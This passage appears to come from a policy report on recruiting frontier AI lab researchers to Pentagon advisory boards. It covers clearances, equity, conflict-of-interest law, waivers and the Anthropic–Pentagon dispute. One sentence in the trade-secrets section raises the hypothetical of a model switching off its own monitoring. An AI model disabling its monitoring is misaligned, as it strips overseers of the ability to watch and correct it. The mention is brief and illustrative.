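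Officials cannot treat everyone as a priority. In September 2026, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). An adjudicator who moves an AI researcher to the front of the line makes other people wait longer, and LawAI doubts that understaffed offices can keep up an emergency pace. Investigators under pressure from a powerful official may also check less carefully or hesitate to report bad news.

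Automation could shorten the wait for everyone. A DCSA official says AI is cutting background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The software is meant to make many small decisions and pass the results to a human. The agency's published averages do not yet show so large a drop for the whole process. By mid-2026, 39 agencies were also using a service that approves the simplest cases automatically, which can save weeks. This service will help researchers with foreign relatives or past drug use much less, because their cases need a human decision.

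Most of these security objections can be avoided if the body sponsors a researcher a year before it needs them, or if the government keeps a standing pool of cleared people, because investigators can then take the usual time. But it is hard to know that far ahead which kind of expert a study will require.

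## Lab jobs, equity and conflict-of-interest law

Frontier labs pay their researchers partly in company shares. A researcher who joined STIB could wait nine months for a clearance and then have to sit out most of the board's work on AI, because those shares would create a conflict of interest under Section 208.

### How labs pay their staff in equity

A stock option lets an employee buy a share later at a price the company fixes when it grants the option. If the share has risen in value by then, the employee still pays the old price. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give the employee a share, usually after a set period of work. OpenAI long used profit participation units, which gave staff a claim on future profits instead of ordinary stock, but it dropped that structure when it reorganized in 2025.

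This equity vests, meaning employees earn it gradually, commonly over four years. People who leave generally keep what has vested and lose the rest, as they did under an older OpenAI exit agreement.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares under options and 1.03 billion under RSUs. At the initial public offering (IPO) price of $83, that averages about $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees, before taxes and the cost of exercising the options, which averages $2.91 a share. The average is a poor guide to any one researcher's holdings, because the prospectus does not show who holds what. None of these RSUs had vested when the stock began trading, so about $85 billion of the total depended on people staying in their jobs.

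### Why the shares are hard to sell

An adviser can end a conflict by selling the shares, but lab employees often cannot sell when they want to. Anthropic's stock began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Most insiders had signed lock-up agreements, which stop them from selling for a time after a listing. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists four further release dates between December 15 and February 2, a much larger release after the company's annual results, and more over the following year. An Anthropic researcher who agreed in December to sell everything might need many months to do it.

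OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported. It has since moved the listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). OpenAI (2025) warns that any transfer of its equity without the company's written consent is void. Using the shares as collateral for a loan counts as a transfer.

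In practice, staff at a private lab wait for the company to organize a share sale. The table lists the main sales and draws on 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) and, for Anthropic, Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*.

| Date | Company | Size of sale | Company valuation | Known limits |
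|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI | $1.5 billion | Not given | Not given |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | $30 million a person; shares held for two years |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic | Less than the $5–6 billion investors offered | About $350 billion | At least a year at the company |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | About $7 billion | $852 billion | Not given |

About 600 people sold shares in OpenAI's October 2025 sale. About 75 of them reached the $30 million cap, and the others averaged about $8.3 million. The two-year rule excluded recent hires from the sale, so a researcher who joined in 2024 could not have used it to sell shares before taking a government seat. Some employees also prefer to wait. 金融界 suggests that Anthropic's sale fell short of investors' demand because staff expected a better price after the IPO.

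### What Section 208 forbids

A prosecutor must prove each of Section 208's several elements. The statute, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* in the U.S. Code, covers officers and employees of the executive branch, including unpaid SGEs such as STIB's members. It also covers part-time reserve officers on duty, such as the technology executives in the Army's Detachment 201.

The law applies only if the person takes part in the matter "personally and substantially" as a government employee. Giving advice or making a recommendation counts, so the law can still apply to a board member when the defense secretary makes the decision.

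The work must also concern a "particular matter", meaning one focused on specific parties or on a clearly identifiable class of people or companies. A debate over whether to increase national science spending is too broad to qualify. A proposal to make frontier labs report their safety tests to the Pentagon probably qualifies, since it concerns a handful of companies. Ethics lawyers call this a particular matter of general applicability. A decision on whether one lab's model is safe enough for a classified network is a matter involving specific parties, to which the strictest rules apply.

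Finally, the matter must have a direct and predictable effect on a financial interest that the adviser knows about. The statute sets no minimum amount. It also counts several interests besides the adviser's own:

- those of a spouse or minor child
- those of a general partner in a business
- those of any organization the adviser serves as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee
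- those of anyone with whom the adviser is negotiating for a job or has arranged one

An engineer who works at a lab is disqualified from matters that affect the lab's finances, even if they own no shares in it. A professor whose spouse holds OpenAI stock is likewise disqualified from matters that affect OpenAI's finances. The rule also covers nonprofit employers. If a board considered making labs pay for outside testing, an evaluator from METR would have to ask whether METR stood to gain.

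Google owns about 14 percent of Anthropic and Amazon nearly 15 percent, Dina reports, citing Bloomberg. A Google DeepMind researcher who owns shares in Google's parent company therefore has a small indirect stake in a competitor. Because the parent company is worth far more than its Anthropic shares, ethics officials would have to decide whether advice about Anthropic could predictably move the parent company's stock.

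Violating Section 208 carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if the violation is willful. Prosecutions are rare. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page from TRAC, which tracks federal enforcement, lists two for fiscal 2026. The law works mainly through ethics officials, who read members' financial disclosures and tell them which matters to avoid. Few advisers would ignore that advice, especially if they also had a clearance to protect.

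Part-time advisers fit awkwardly into this system. *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989), a study for a federal agency on administrative procedure, started from the premise that the rules for these advisers grew out of three sets of laws, none of which Congress drafted for that purpose. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which oversees executive-branch ethics rules, has since written exemptions with advisers in mind. According to the Federal Register (1996) notice that issued most of them, Congress had taken the power to write such exemptions away from individual agencies. The Pentagon therefore cannot exempt AI researchers by itself, but OGE could do so without a new law.

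### Small holdings and outside jobs

OGE exempts small holdings of securities only if they are publicly traded. Under limits that date from 2002 and still appear to apply, an adviser working on a matter that involves specific parties may own up to $15,000 of stock in the companies that are parties. The limit is $25,000 for companies that are affected but are not parties, as when a board reviews a competitor's product. For matters of general applicability, the limits are $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them combined. Shares owned by a spouse or minor children count toward each limit.

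These amounts are tiny by the standards of a frontier lab. At the closing price on November 20, $15,000 would buy about 170 Anthropic shares. Private shares get no exemption, so an OpenAI employee with $500 of stock is in a worse position than an Anthropic employee with $10,000. Options probably aren't exempt either, because the regulation's definition of a security lists stocks and bonds but not options.

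Diversified mutual funds are exempt whatever their value, so a researcher who sells lab stock can put the money into a broad fund without worrying about which companies it owns. A technology fund would be a poor choice because the exemption doesn't cover funds that concentrate on one sector. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)*, an Energy Department employee has $75,000 in a fund that invests in utilities. The diversified-fund exemption does not let that employee work on matters affecting a utility in the fund.

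Another exemption, meant for people like STIB's members, lets an SGE on a FACA committee work on a matter of general applicability even though it affects their outside employer. According to guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services, the matter must not affect the employer differently from others in its class, and the adviser must be a real employee of the outside organization, which would exclude many consultants. The exemption does not cover stock in the employer.

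That last limit matters most for frontier labs. A professor's interest in a university is mostly a salary, as is an evaluator's interest in METR, so the exemption lets both advise on general AI rules. A lab researcher's salary is exempt too, but the researcher will usually also have equity. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014) has a separate exemption for federal employees on leave from a university, but no equivalent for those on leave from a company. In AI, the rules favor professors over engineers, though they were not written to do so.

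### Waivers and taxes

An adviser whose interests are not exempt can ask for one of two waivers. Any federal employee can receive a waiver under subsection (b)(1) if the official who appoints them decides that the interest is too small to affect their work. Only SGEs on FACA committees can receive a (b)(3) waiver, which allows a substantial interest if the official certifies that the government's need for the person outweighs the possible conflict.

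The (b)(3) waiver suits AI researchers much better. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Individual Waivers* lets the official consider the type of interest, who holds it, its value, and how strongly the committee's work would affect it. The official may also consider how rare the person's qualifications are and how hard it would be to find someone similar without the conflict. Those last two factors could be a persuasive argument for a waiver if the committee were studying how labs detect deception in unreleased models.

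The official must issue the waiver before the adviser starts work on the matter. The waiver can cover shares the adviser expects to receive later if it describes them specifically enough. Agencies are supposed to consult OGE when practicable, but OGE cannot veto the decision. Members of the public can request a copy of the waiver, though the agency may black out confidential details.

Under 26 U.S.C. 1043, regular federal employees who sell assets to avoid a conflict can defer capital gains tax if they reinvest the proceeds in Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. The ethics rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) set out how the deferral applies. Special government employees (SGEs) are not eligible, so an engineer who sells equity to join an advisory board for a few meetings a year must pay the tax without deferral.

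### One researcher in three kinds of seat

Suppose a researcher at a publicly traded lab holds $4 million in vested shares, which they bought through options for $100,000, and $6 million in unvested RSUs. A government body wants their advice on standards for testing frontier models, which would apply to about six companies and cost each of them money. A few months later, it asks whether the Pentagon should use a model made by their own lab.

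| Seat | General testing standards | The lab's own model |
|---|---|---|
| SGE on a FACA committee | Needs a waiver because of the equity | Should stay out; a waiver would be hard to defend |
| Representative member of a FACA committee | May take part and speak for the lab | Section 208 does not apply, but the committee would probably exclude them |
| Consultant to a JASON-style contractor | Depends on the contractor's rules | Section 208 does not apply, but the contractor would probably exclude them |

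For the SGE, the standards are a particular matter of general applicability. The researcher's salary is exempt, but the $4 million in shares is far above the limit for small holdings. Ethics officials would probably treat the RSUs as a conflict too, because their value depends on the share price. If the standards moved that price by 1 percent, the researcher would gain or lose about $100,000.

A (b)(3) waiver for the standards would be defensible if officials couldn't find another expert with the same knowledge. The standards would affect several labs in much the same way, and other members could check the researcher's advice. On the other hand, $10 million may be most of what the researcher owns.

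The researcher could sell the vested shares to avoid asking for a waiver. Federal tax on the $3.9 million gain, at the top rate of 23.8 percent, would be about $930,000, plus any state tax. Much of that tax would have come due eventually, so the real cost is paying it early and missing any later rise in the stock. The researcher would still have the RSUs, and could get rid of them only by leaving the lab or persuading it to cancel them. Either way, they would give up $6 million for an unpaid seat.

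The exemption for outside employment does not cover advice on the lab's own model, because the lab is a party. The lab's financial interest would then disqualify the researcher even if they had no equity. An official could legally sign a waiver, but would have to explain why nobody else could judge the model. The board could instead invite the lab to send a briefer and let members without a stake write the advice.

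A representative member is not covered by Section 208 and can openly argue for the lab's interests, but the government then gets the lab's position rather than an expert's independent judgment. The researcher also could not normally join STIB as a representative.

A JASON consultant also falls outside Section 208, as long as they actually work for the contractor. Federal contracting rules have long required checks for personal conflicts among contractors' staff who help with government purchasing. A scientific study of testing standards might not trigger those checks, but advice on whether to buy a particular model might. Federally funded research centers must also avoid conflicts that would compromise their objectivity. The terms on JASON members' shares do not appear to be public, so the consultant form may be more lenient than the SGE form or just less visible.

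### David Sacks's waivers

The best-known recent waivers went to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. Sacks was an SGE and remained a partner at his firm, Craft Ventures. On March 5, 2025, the White House gave him a (b)(1) waiver to work on cryptocurrency policy.

Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned its terms in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Sacks and his firm had sold more than $200 million in crypto assets, of which at least $85 million was his own. He kept interests in private digital-asset companies worth less than 3.8 percent of his investment assets. The White House accepted that his work could affect their value but judged them too small a share of his wealth to influence him.

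A small share of a large fortune can still be a lot of money. Shontell (2025), in *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?*, puts Sacks's net worth at about $2 billion, and 3.8 percent of that is $76 million. The percentage and the net worth estimate measure slightly different things, so $76 million is only a rough ceiling. A lab researcher with $10 million in equity would have much less money at stake, but could not defend it as a small share of their wealth if it was most of what they owned.

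Sacks's AI holdings caused a larger dispute. He gave up investments in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and Craft Ventures kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to a December 2025 NPR story carried by The Public's Radio. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis and allowed Sacks to profit from his position.

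Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments, that the job had cost him a lot of money, and that OGE had approved his waivers and found no conflicts. The claim that OGE found no conflicts is hard to reconcile with the waivers, since an official needs a waiver only if there is a conflict. The March document, as Warren quotes it, noted that OGE had been consulted but left the decision to the White House. Sacks may well have lost money by serving, but his remaining investments could still have influenced his advice.

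The number of days Sacks had worked was also in dispute. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025) reports the lawmakers' calculation that he would have reached the SGE limit of 130 days on May 29, 2025 if he had worked every calendar day since the inauguration, or on July 25 if he had worked every business day. The lawmakers sent their letter on the administration's 166th business day.

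The lawmakers did not know how many days Sacks had actually worked. He had said before taking the job that he wanted to spend half his time in Washington. Half of 166 days is 83, well under the 130-day limit, though agencies generally count part of a day as a full day. An ordinary STIB member would be unlikely to come close to the limit.

Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury proposed the SEER Act, which would have required OGE's agreement for Sacks's waivers and made his financial disclosure public. Similar rules for AI advisers would make waivers easier to trust, but some researchers might refuse a seat rather than publish their finances.

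### The National Security Commission on AI

An earlier body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, recruited from the top of the technology industry and attracted similar criticism. Congress created the 15-member commission in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it while he still owned billions of dollars of stock in Google's parent company. Other members held senior posts at Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google.

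The commission's March 2021 final report urged the government to raise spending on nondefense AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any rules. Walter Shaub, a former director of OGE, told CNBC that the investments were a conflict of interest but technically legal.

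Section 208 offers little protection against this kind of conflict. Much of the commission's advice was on broad national policy, which may not count as a particular matter even when it would help a member's investments. STIB's narrower assignments are more likely to count. A lab researcher could therefore be allowed to urge more federal spending on AI but not to help write a testing standard, even though the spending might be worth more to their employer.

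The commission shows that people with large holdings will serve and can give a government detailed advice. But its industry members, like PCAST's, were mostly executives, whose conflicts were easy to see. A less prominent engineer's restricted stock units would attract much less attention from reporters.

### Conflicts that remain after the shares are sold

Selling shares removes a financial interest, but an adviser can favor a company for other reasons. Someone who spent five years developing a lab's safety methods may sincerely believe in them and find it hard to judge a rival approach. They may also still have friends at the lab. Anthropic's staff receive a special class of stock that has no economic rights but gives them a formal role in the company through votes on a few matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

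Federal ethics rules only partly address loyalty to a former employer. For a year after leaving an employer, a federal employee should generally stay out of matters in which that employer is a party, if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. The agency can permit an exception. A researcher who resigned in protest may have the opposite bias and too readily believe the worst about their former lab.

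Access to competitors' secrets is a separate problem, which members cannot solve by selling their shares. A board that studies AI security may see confidential information from several labs. If one of its members works at Anthropic, OpenAI may not want to tell the board how it protects its model weights. Federal law makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets, and the member could promise never to repeat what they learned. But they would still remember it when they returned to their job and had to choose between two designs.

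The board could give a member who works at an AI lab only part of the material, or ask them to leave during a competitor's briefing. If several members work at different labs, though, each would miss a different part of the study. People who have left the industry cause less difficulty, although their former lab's competitors may worry that they will go back.

A wish to be rehired is the hardest of these conflicts for an ethics official to detect. Section 208 applies once an adviser starts negotiating for a job, but not while they only hope for one. A researcher who leaves a lab to serve for two years may expect to return to an industry where a few companies employ most of the people who do similar work, which would give them a reason not to embarrass any of those companies. Academics can also be reluctant to embarrass a lab if they depend on it for access to models or expect their students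 to work there.

A body can reduce this risk by asking a member to agree not to join an affected company for a year or two afterward. That would make its advice more credible, but it would be a serious sacrifice for an engineer in their early thirties, though a very small one for a tenured professor.

### Do strict rules keep out the people who know most?

Sacks's defenders argue that strict conflict rules leave the government with advisers who don't understand the technology. Shontell contrasts him with the late Senator Orrin Hatch, who asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 how Facebook made money. She thinks Sacks's competence is well worth the risk that he and his friends will benefit from his advice, though she also wants full transparency and no major conflicts. Sacks told her that people in the private sector gain experience that academics and think tank staff lack.

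This argument is stronger for frontier AI than for most subjects, because the few companies that train the models pay their researchers in equity. A board that excluded everyone with a stake in a lab would lose nearly all of those researchers and favor senior academics.

A board can get expert advice on frontier AI without appointing members who have conflicts of interest. Embedded evaluators have worked inside labs without owning shares in them, and some former employees have sold theirs. Lab employees can also brief a board without joining it, as Peter Norvig of Google did for JASON's 2016 study of AI. Briefers choose what to reveal, so briefings work best if at least one board member knows enough to question them.

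Section 208 does not exclude people as completely as its critics suggest. Sacks served with waivers, and a researcher with lab stock could join STIB and work on missile ranges. But a board would recruit that researcher to work on AI, where the stock could create a conflict. Nobody has published a count of AI experts who declined a seat because of their equity, so it is uncertain how many the law keeps out.

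A conflict is also most dangerous on the questions where inside knowledge is most useful. The only people who know that one of a lab's safety tests is unreliable may be those who have worked there, and they may lose money if the government finds out. This is a good reason to keep researchers out of decisions about their own lab, even if no other member knows its models as well.

For general standards, a published (b)(3) waiver seems a reasonable compromise, especially if the board includes people from more than one lab and some with no stake in any. Members from rival labs could catch one another's self-serving advice. They would still share an interest in standards that cost their labs little to meet, so at least a few of the people who write the final recommendations should own no lab stock.

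## Why candidates and employers decline, and why governments refuse them

A researcher who is a US citizen, has a clearance and has sold every conflicting share may still not join the advisory body. The researcher may not want to, the employer may object, or officials may prefer someone else. In 2026, official refusal became much more likely for people from Anthropic after the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain.

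### Pay and time away from the lab

Full-time government jobs pay far less than frontier labs. Most federal salaries top out a little under $200,000 a year. In 2025, frontier labs commonly advertised base salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 or more for research engineers, plus equity.

An advisory seat costs much less because the member keeps their ordinary job. A researcher who earns $500,000 for 260 working days a year would lose about $23,000 by taking unpaid leave for 12 days of STIB meetings. Seven weeks with JASON would cost about $67,000, minus a consulting fee whose current rate does not appear to be public. The lab could also keep paying the researcher, since the federal ban on outside pay for government work exempts SGEs. Any equity they had to sell or give up would cost most lab staff far more than the lost salary.

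Time away from work may matter more than salary. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. At that pace, a researcher who left for seven weeks would miss about as much progress as 14 weeks used to bring, or nine to 21 weeks given METR's uncertainty. The researcher might also spend that time on something unrelated to AI, such as a missile test site.

### Objections to military and surveillance work

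Some AI researchers refuse any military work, while others object only to particular uses, though most of the survey evidence is old. In April 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote, and Google let the contract lapse.

Surveys from around that time found more mixed views. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but were less opposed to other military uses, especially logistics. CSET surveyed 160 American AI professionals for a 2020 report and found most felt positive or neutral about Pentagon-funded projects. Both surveys predate ChatGPT. Also, someone who would not build a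 weapon might still agree to advise on one. In 2024, about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts.

No comparable recent survey of frontier lab staff appears to exist. The best current evidence is a legal brief that employees of OpenAI and Google filed in March 2026, and again in April, in support of Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. They signed "in their personal capacities", according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The brief shows that some people at rival labs cared enough to side publicly with a competitor, but not how many would decline a seat.

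Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon prohibited only lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, based his objections partly on reliability, telling officials that its AI model, Claude, could not yet carry out autonomous warfare dependably. A researcher who shares that judgment has a reason to decline a seat on an advisory board, but also a reason to accept, because the board would want to hear that kind of technical judgment.

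Such a researcher's decision to join may depend on whether they expect officials to listen. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted AI ethics principles that the Defense Innovation Board, one of STIB's two predecessors, had proposed. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy does not mention those principles, as Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) points out. The strategy instead directs the department to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts.

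### Why an employer might say no

Labs have said little publicly about how they handle requests to lend staff to classified panels, so their likely reasons for declining have to be inferred from their incentives and the law.

The simplest reason for a lab to decline is that it has few people who can do a given job. An advisory body will probably ask for someone senior, such as the person who runs tests for deception in AI models, and the lab may need that person most in the weeks before a release. Losing the researcher permanently would be worse than losing a few days of their time each year. They may enjoy the work and leave for government, or meet a rival lab's research director on the panel and take a job at that lab.

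Trade secrets are a bigger worry, because an employee with a clearance must still keep the lab's secrets. If a panel asks an engineer whether their company has ever seen a model switch off its own monitoring, the truthful answer may be confidential. Federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret to the government in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and a safeguard's failure in testing is rarely a crime. A California law in force since January 2026 also protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to federal authorities, but neither law covers ordinary technical advice.

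The lab could solve this by agreeing in writing to what the employee may discuss. The panel would then hear roughly what an official company briefer would have told it.

A seat can also complicate the lab's sales to the government. Under federal contracting rules, a company that helps write the specifications for a purchase can lose the right to compete for it. A board member who serves as an individual does not act for the lab, but if the lab won a contract, a losing bidder could complain that it had inside information. A lab that hopes to sell models to the Pentagon may therefore keep its staff off any panel that discusses which models to buy.

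Antitrust law is a concern when several labs have people on the same panel. Competitors cannot legally agree on prices or on holding back products, and an official's invitation does not generally excuse them. The government can offer some legal protection through formal voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct industry for national defense. An ordinary advisory board has no such agreement, so a company lawyer would probably want a government lawyer at meetings, a written agenda and no discussion of release dates.

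NSPM-11 plans a reserve of outside AI experts but does not explain how it will work. The law firm Crowell & Moring asks in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) on what terms the government would get access to company staff and proprietary knowledge, and whether taking part will become an unwritten condition of doing business with the Pentagon. A lab under such pressure might supply people, but perhaps not the ones it values most.

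### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Until early 2026, the Pentagon trusted Anthropic with classified work. DCSA had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's two prohibitions were in force throughout.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the model. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the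 military could do any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth formalized the designation on March 3. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The main justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation, that it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

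The Pentagon relied on two laws, and challenges under them go to different courts. Anthropic sued in both on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Main risk at issue | An adversary sabotages or subverts a national security system | Any person manipulates a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
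| Ruling | August 27, 2026: for Anthropic | September 25, 2026: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a hearing before acting. She found no evidence that Anthropic could reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin doubted that officials feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

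Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case, thinks Lin undervalued the military's need for certainty. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects when a supplier of essential technology reserves control over lawful military uses.

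The appeals court reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic's training shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at subversion and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes.

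On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018, but three cases are a small sample.

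The Pentagon has been moving its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers. Its chief technology officer confirmed in September that 90 percent of the work had left Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department expected to finish within weeks. Even a win in court might not bring the work back, since Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier.

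### NSPM-11's rule on ending contracts

NSPM-11, a White House memorandum that Trump signed while both cases were pending, applies to more than one company. It directs the Pentagon, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. It also covers subcontracts. Agencies may terminate for default, which treats the company as having broken the contract, or for convenience, which does not.

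Under one of those policies, no company should be able to block, disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system the military depends on. It is unclear whether a limit in a contract falls under this policy. Crowell & Moring thinks the rule is aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. But Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits, so the company could argue that it was never able to block anything. The memorandum also does not specify how many incidents make a pattern.

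Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, for purposes such as testing or sharing intelligence about threats, and must report each exception to two senior White House advisers within 30 days. An agency that wanted technical help from an excluded company could use such an exception, but it would have to defend the choice to the White House.

*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* includes assessments of the memorandum by two former officials. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, sees the memorandum as an attempt to gain leverage over technology that the government depends on but cannot build. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country benefits if it loses the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

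### An Anthropic employee's chance of a seat

No published rule bars Anthropic's employees from advising the government. The designations cover the company's products and services, and NSPM-11 covers contracts. None of SEAD 4's 13 guidelines makes an employer's dispute with the Pentagon a reason to refuse a clearance. The appeals court upheld the exclusion because Anthropic had rejected a contract term, which an individual researcher has not done.

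The rest of this paragraph is inference. An Anthropic employee probably has very little chance of joining STIB at present. Michael, who reviews the board's candidate list as under secretary, described Anthropic as a hostile party. He could leave a name off the list without giving a reason, and the candidate would have little to challenge in court.

JASON's members could still choose an Anthropic researcher, but whoever manages the group is a Pentagon contractor and may be nervous about it. Lawyers at Blank Rome have suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor might extend that caution to Anthropic's researchers. Hegseth's ban on doing any business with Anthropic would have encouraged this, although Lin ruled that he had no authority to impose it. A consulting agreement with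 a researcher is also different from doing business with the researcher's employer.

Agencies outside the Pentagon's leadership may be more open. In April 2026, while the dispute was in court, Amodei talked with White House officials about working together on Anthropic's Mythos model. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA started using the model around the same time.

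The most direct evidence about individuals comes from CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. In April 2026 the department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run it. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's unnamed sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Representative Ro Khanna wrote that many people blamed his removal on the administration's hostility toward the company (Khanna, 2026).

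The department's account is milder. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing his entry paperwork. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. Fall resigned in July, and CAISI still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

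If the Post's sources are right, leaving Anthropic may not be enough to satisfy officials. That would seriously hurt recruitment, because former employees are otherwise among the easiest lab experts to appoint. But this is only one case, and running an agency is a more prominent job than sitting on a board of 40. Employees of other labs probably face less suspicion, though those who signed the brief for Anthropic might wonder whether their signatures would count against them.

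Governments can have fair reasons for this caution. Officials speak more freely in front of advisers they trust, and an adviser whose company is suing the Pentagon would have to stay out of anything related to the dispute. These concerns justify keeping that adviser out of some meetings, but they are a much weaker reason to refuse everyone who has worked at one of the few companies that build frontier models.

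### How secure a seat is

Members who get a seat can lose it suddenly. In April 2025, Hegseth removed everyone, regardless of individual conduct, from the Pentagon advisory boards covered by a 45-day review. *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members* (Maher, 2025) reports that the order applied to any panel whose members neither the president nor Congress had appointed.

Hegseth wrote that the department needed "fresh thinking to drive bold changes." A Pentagon spokesman added that the removals would support new priorities and make better use of resources (Jones 2025, *Pentagon chief removes service members of panels subjected to a recent review*). The department later rebuilt some of the boards. It named a new Defense Policy Board, whose members also need their terms renewed every year (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon announces new Defense Policy Board chaired by Robert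 Lighthizer*). The merger that created STIB in January 2026 gave officials another chance to choose members.

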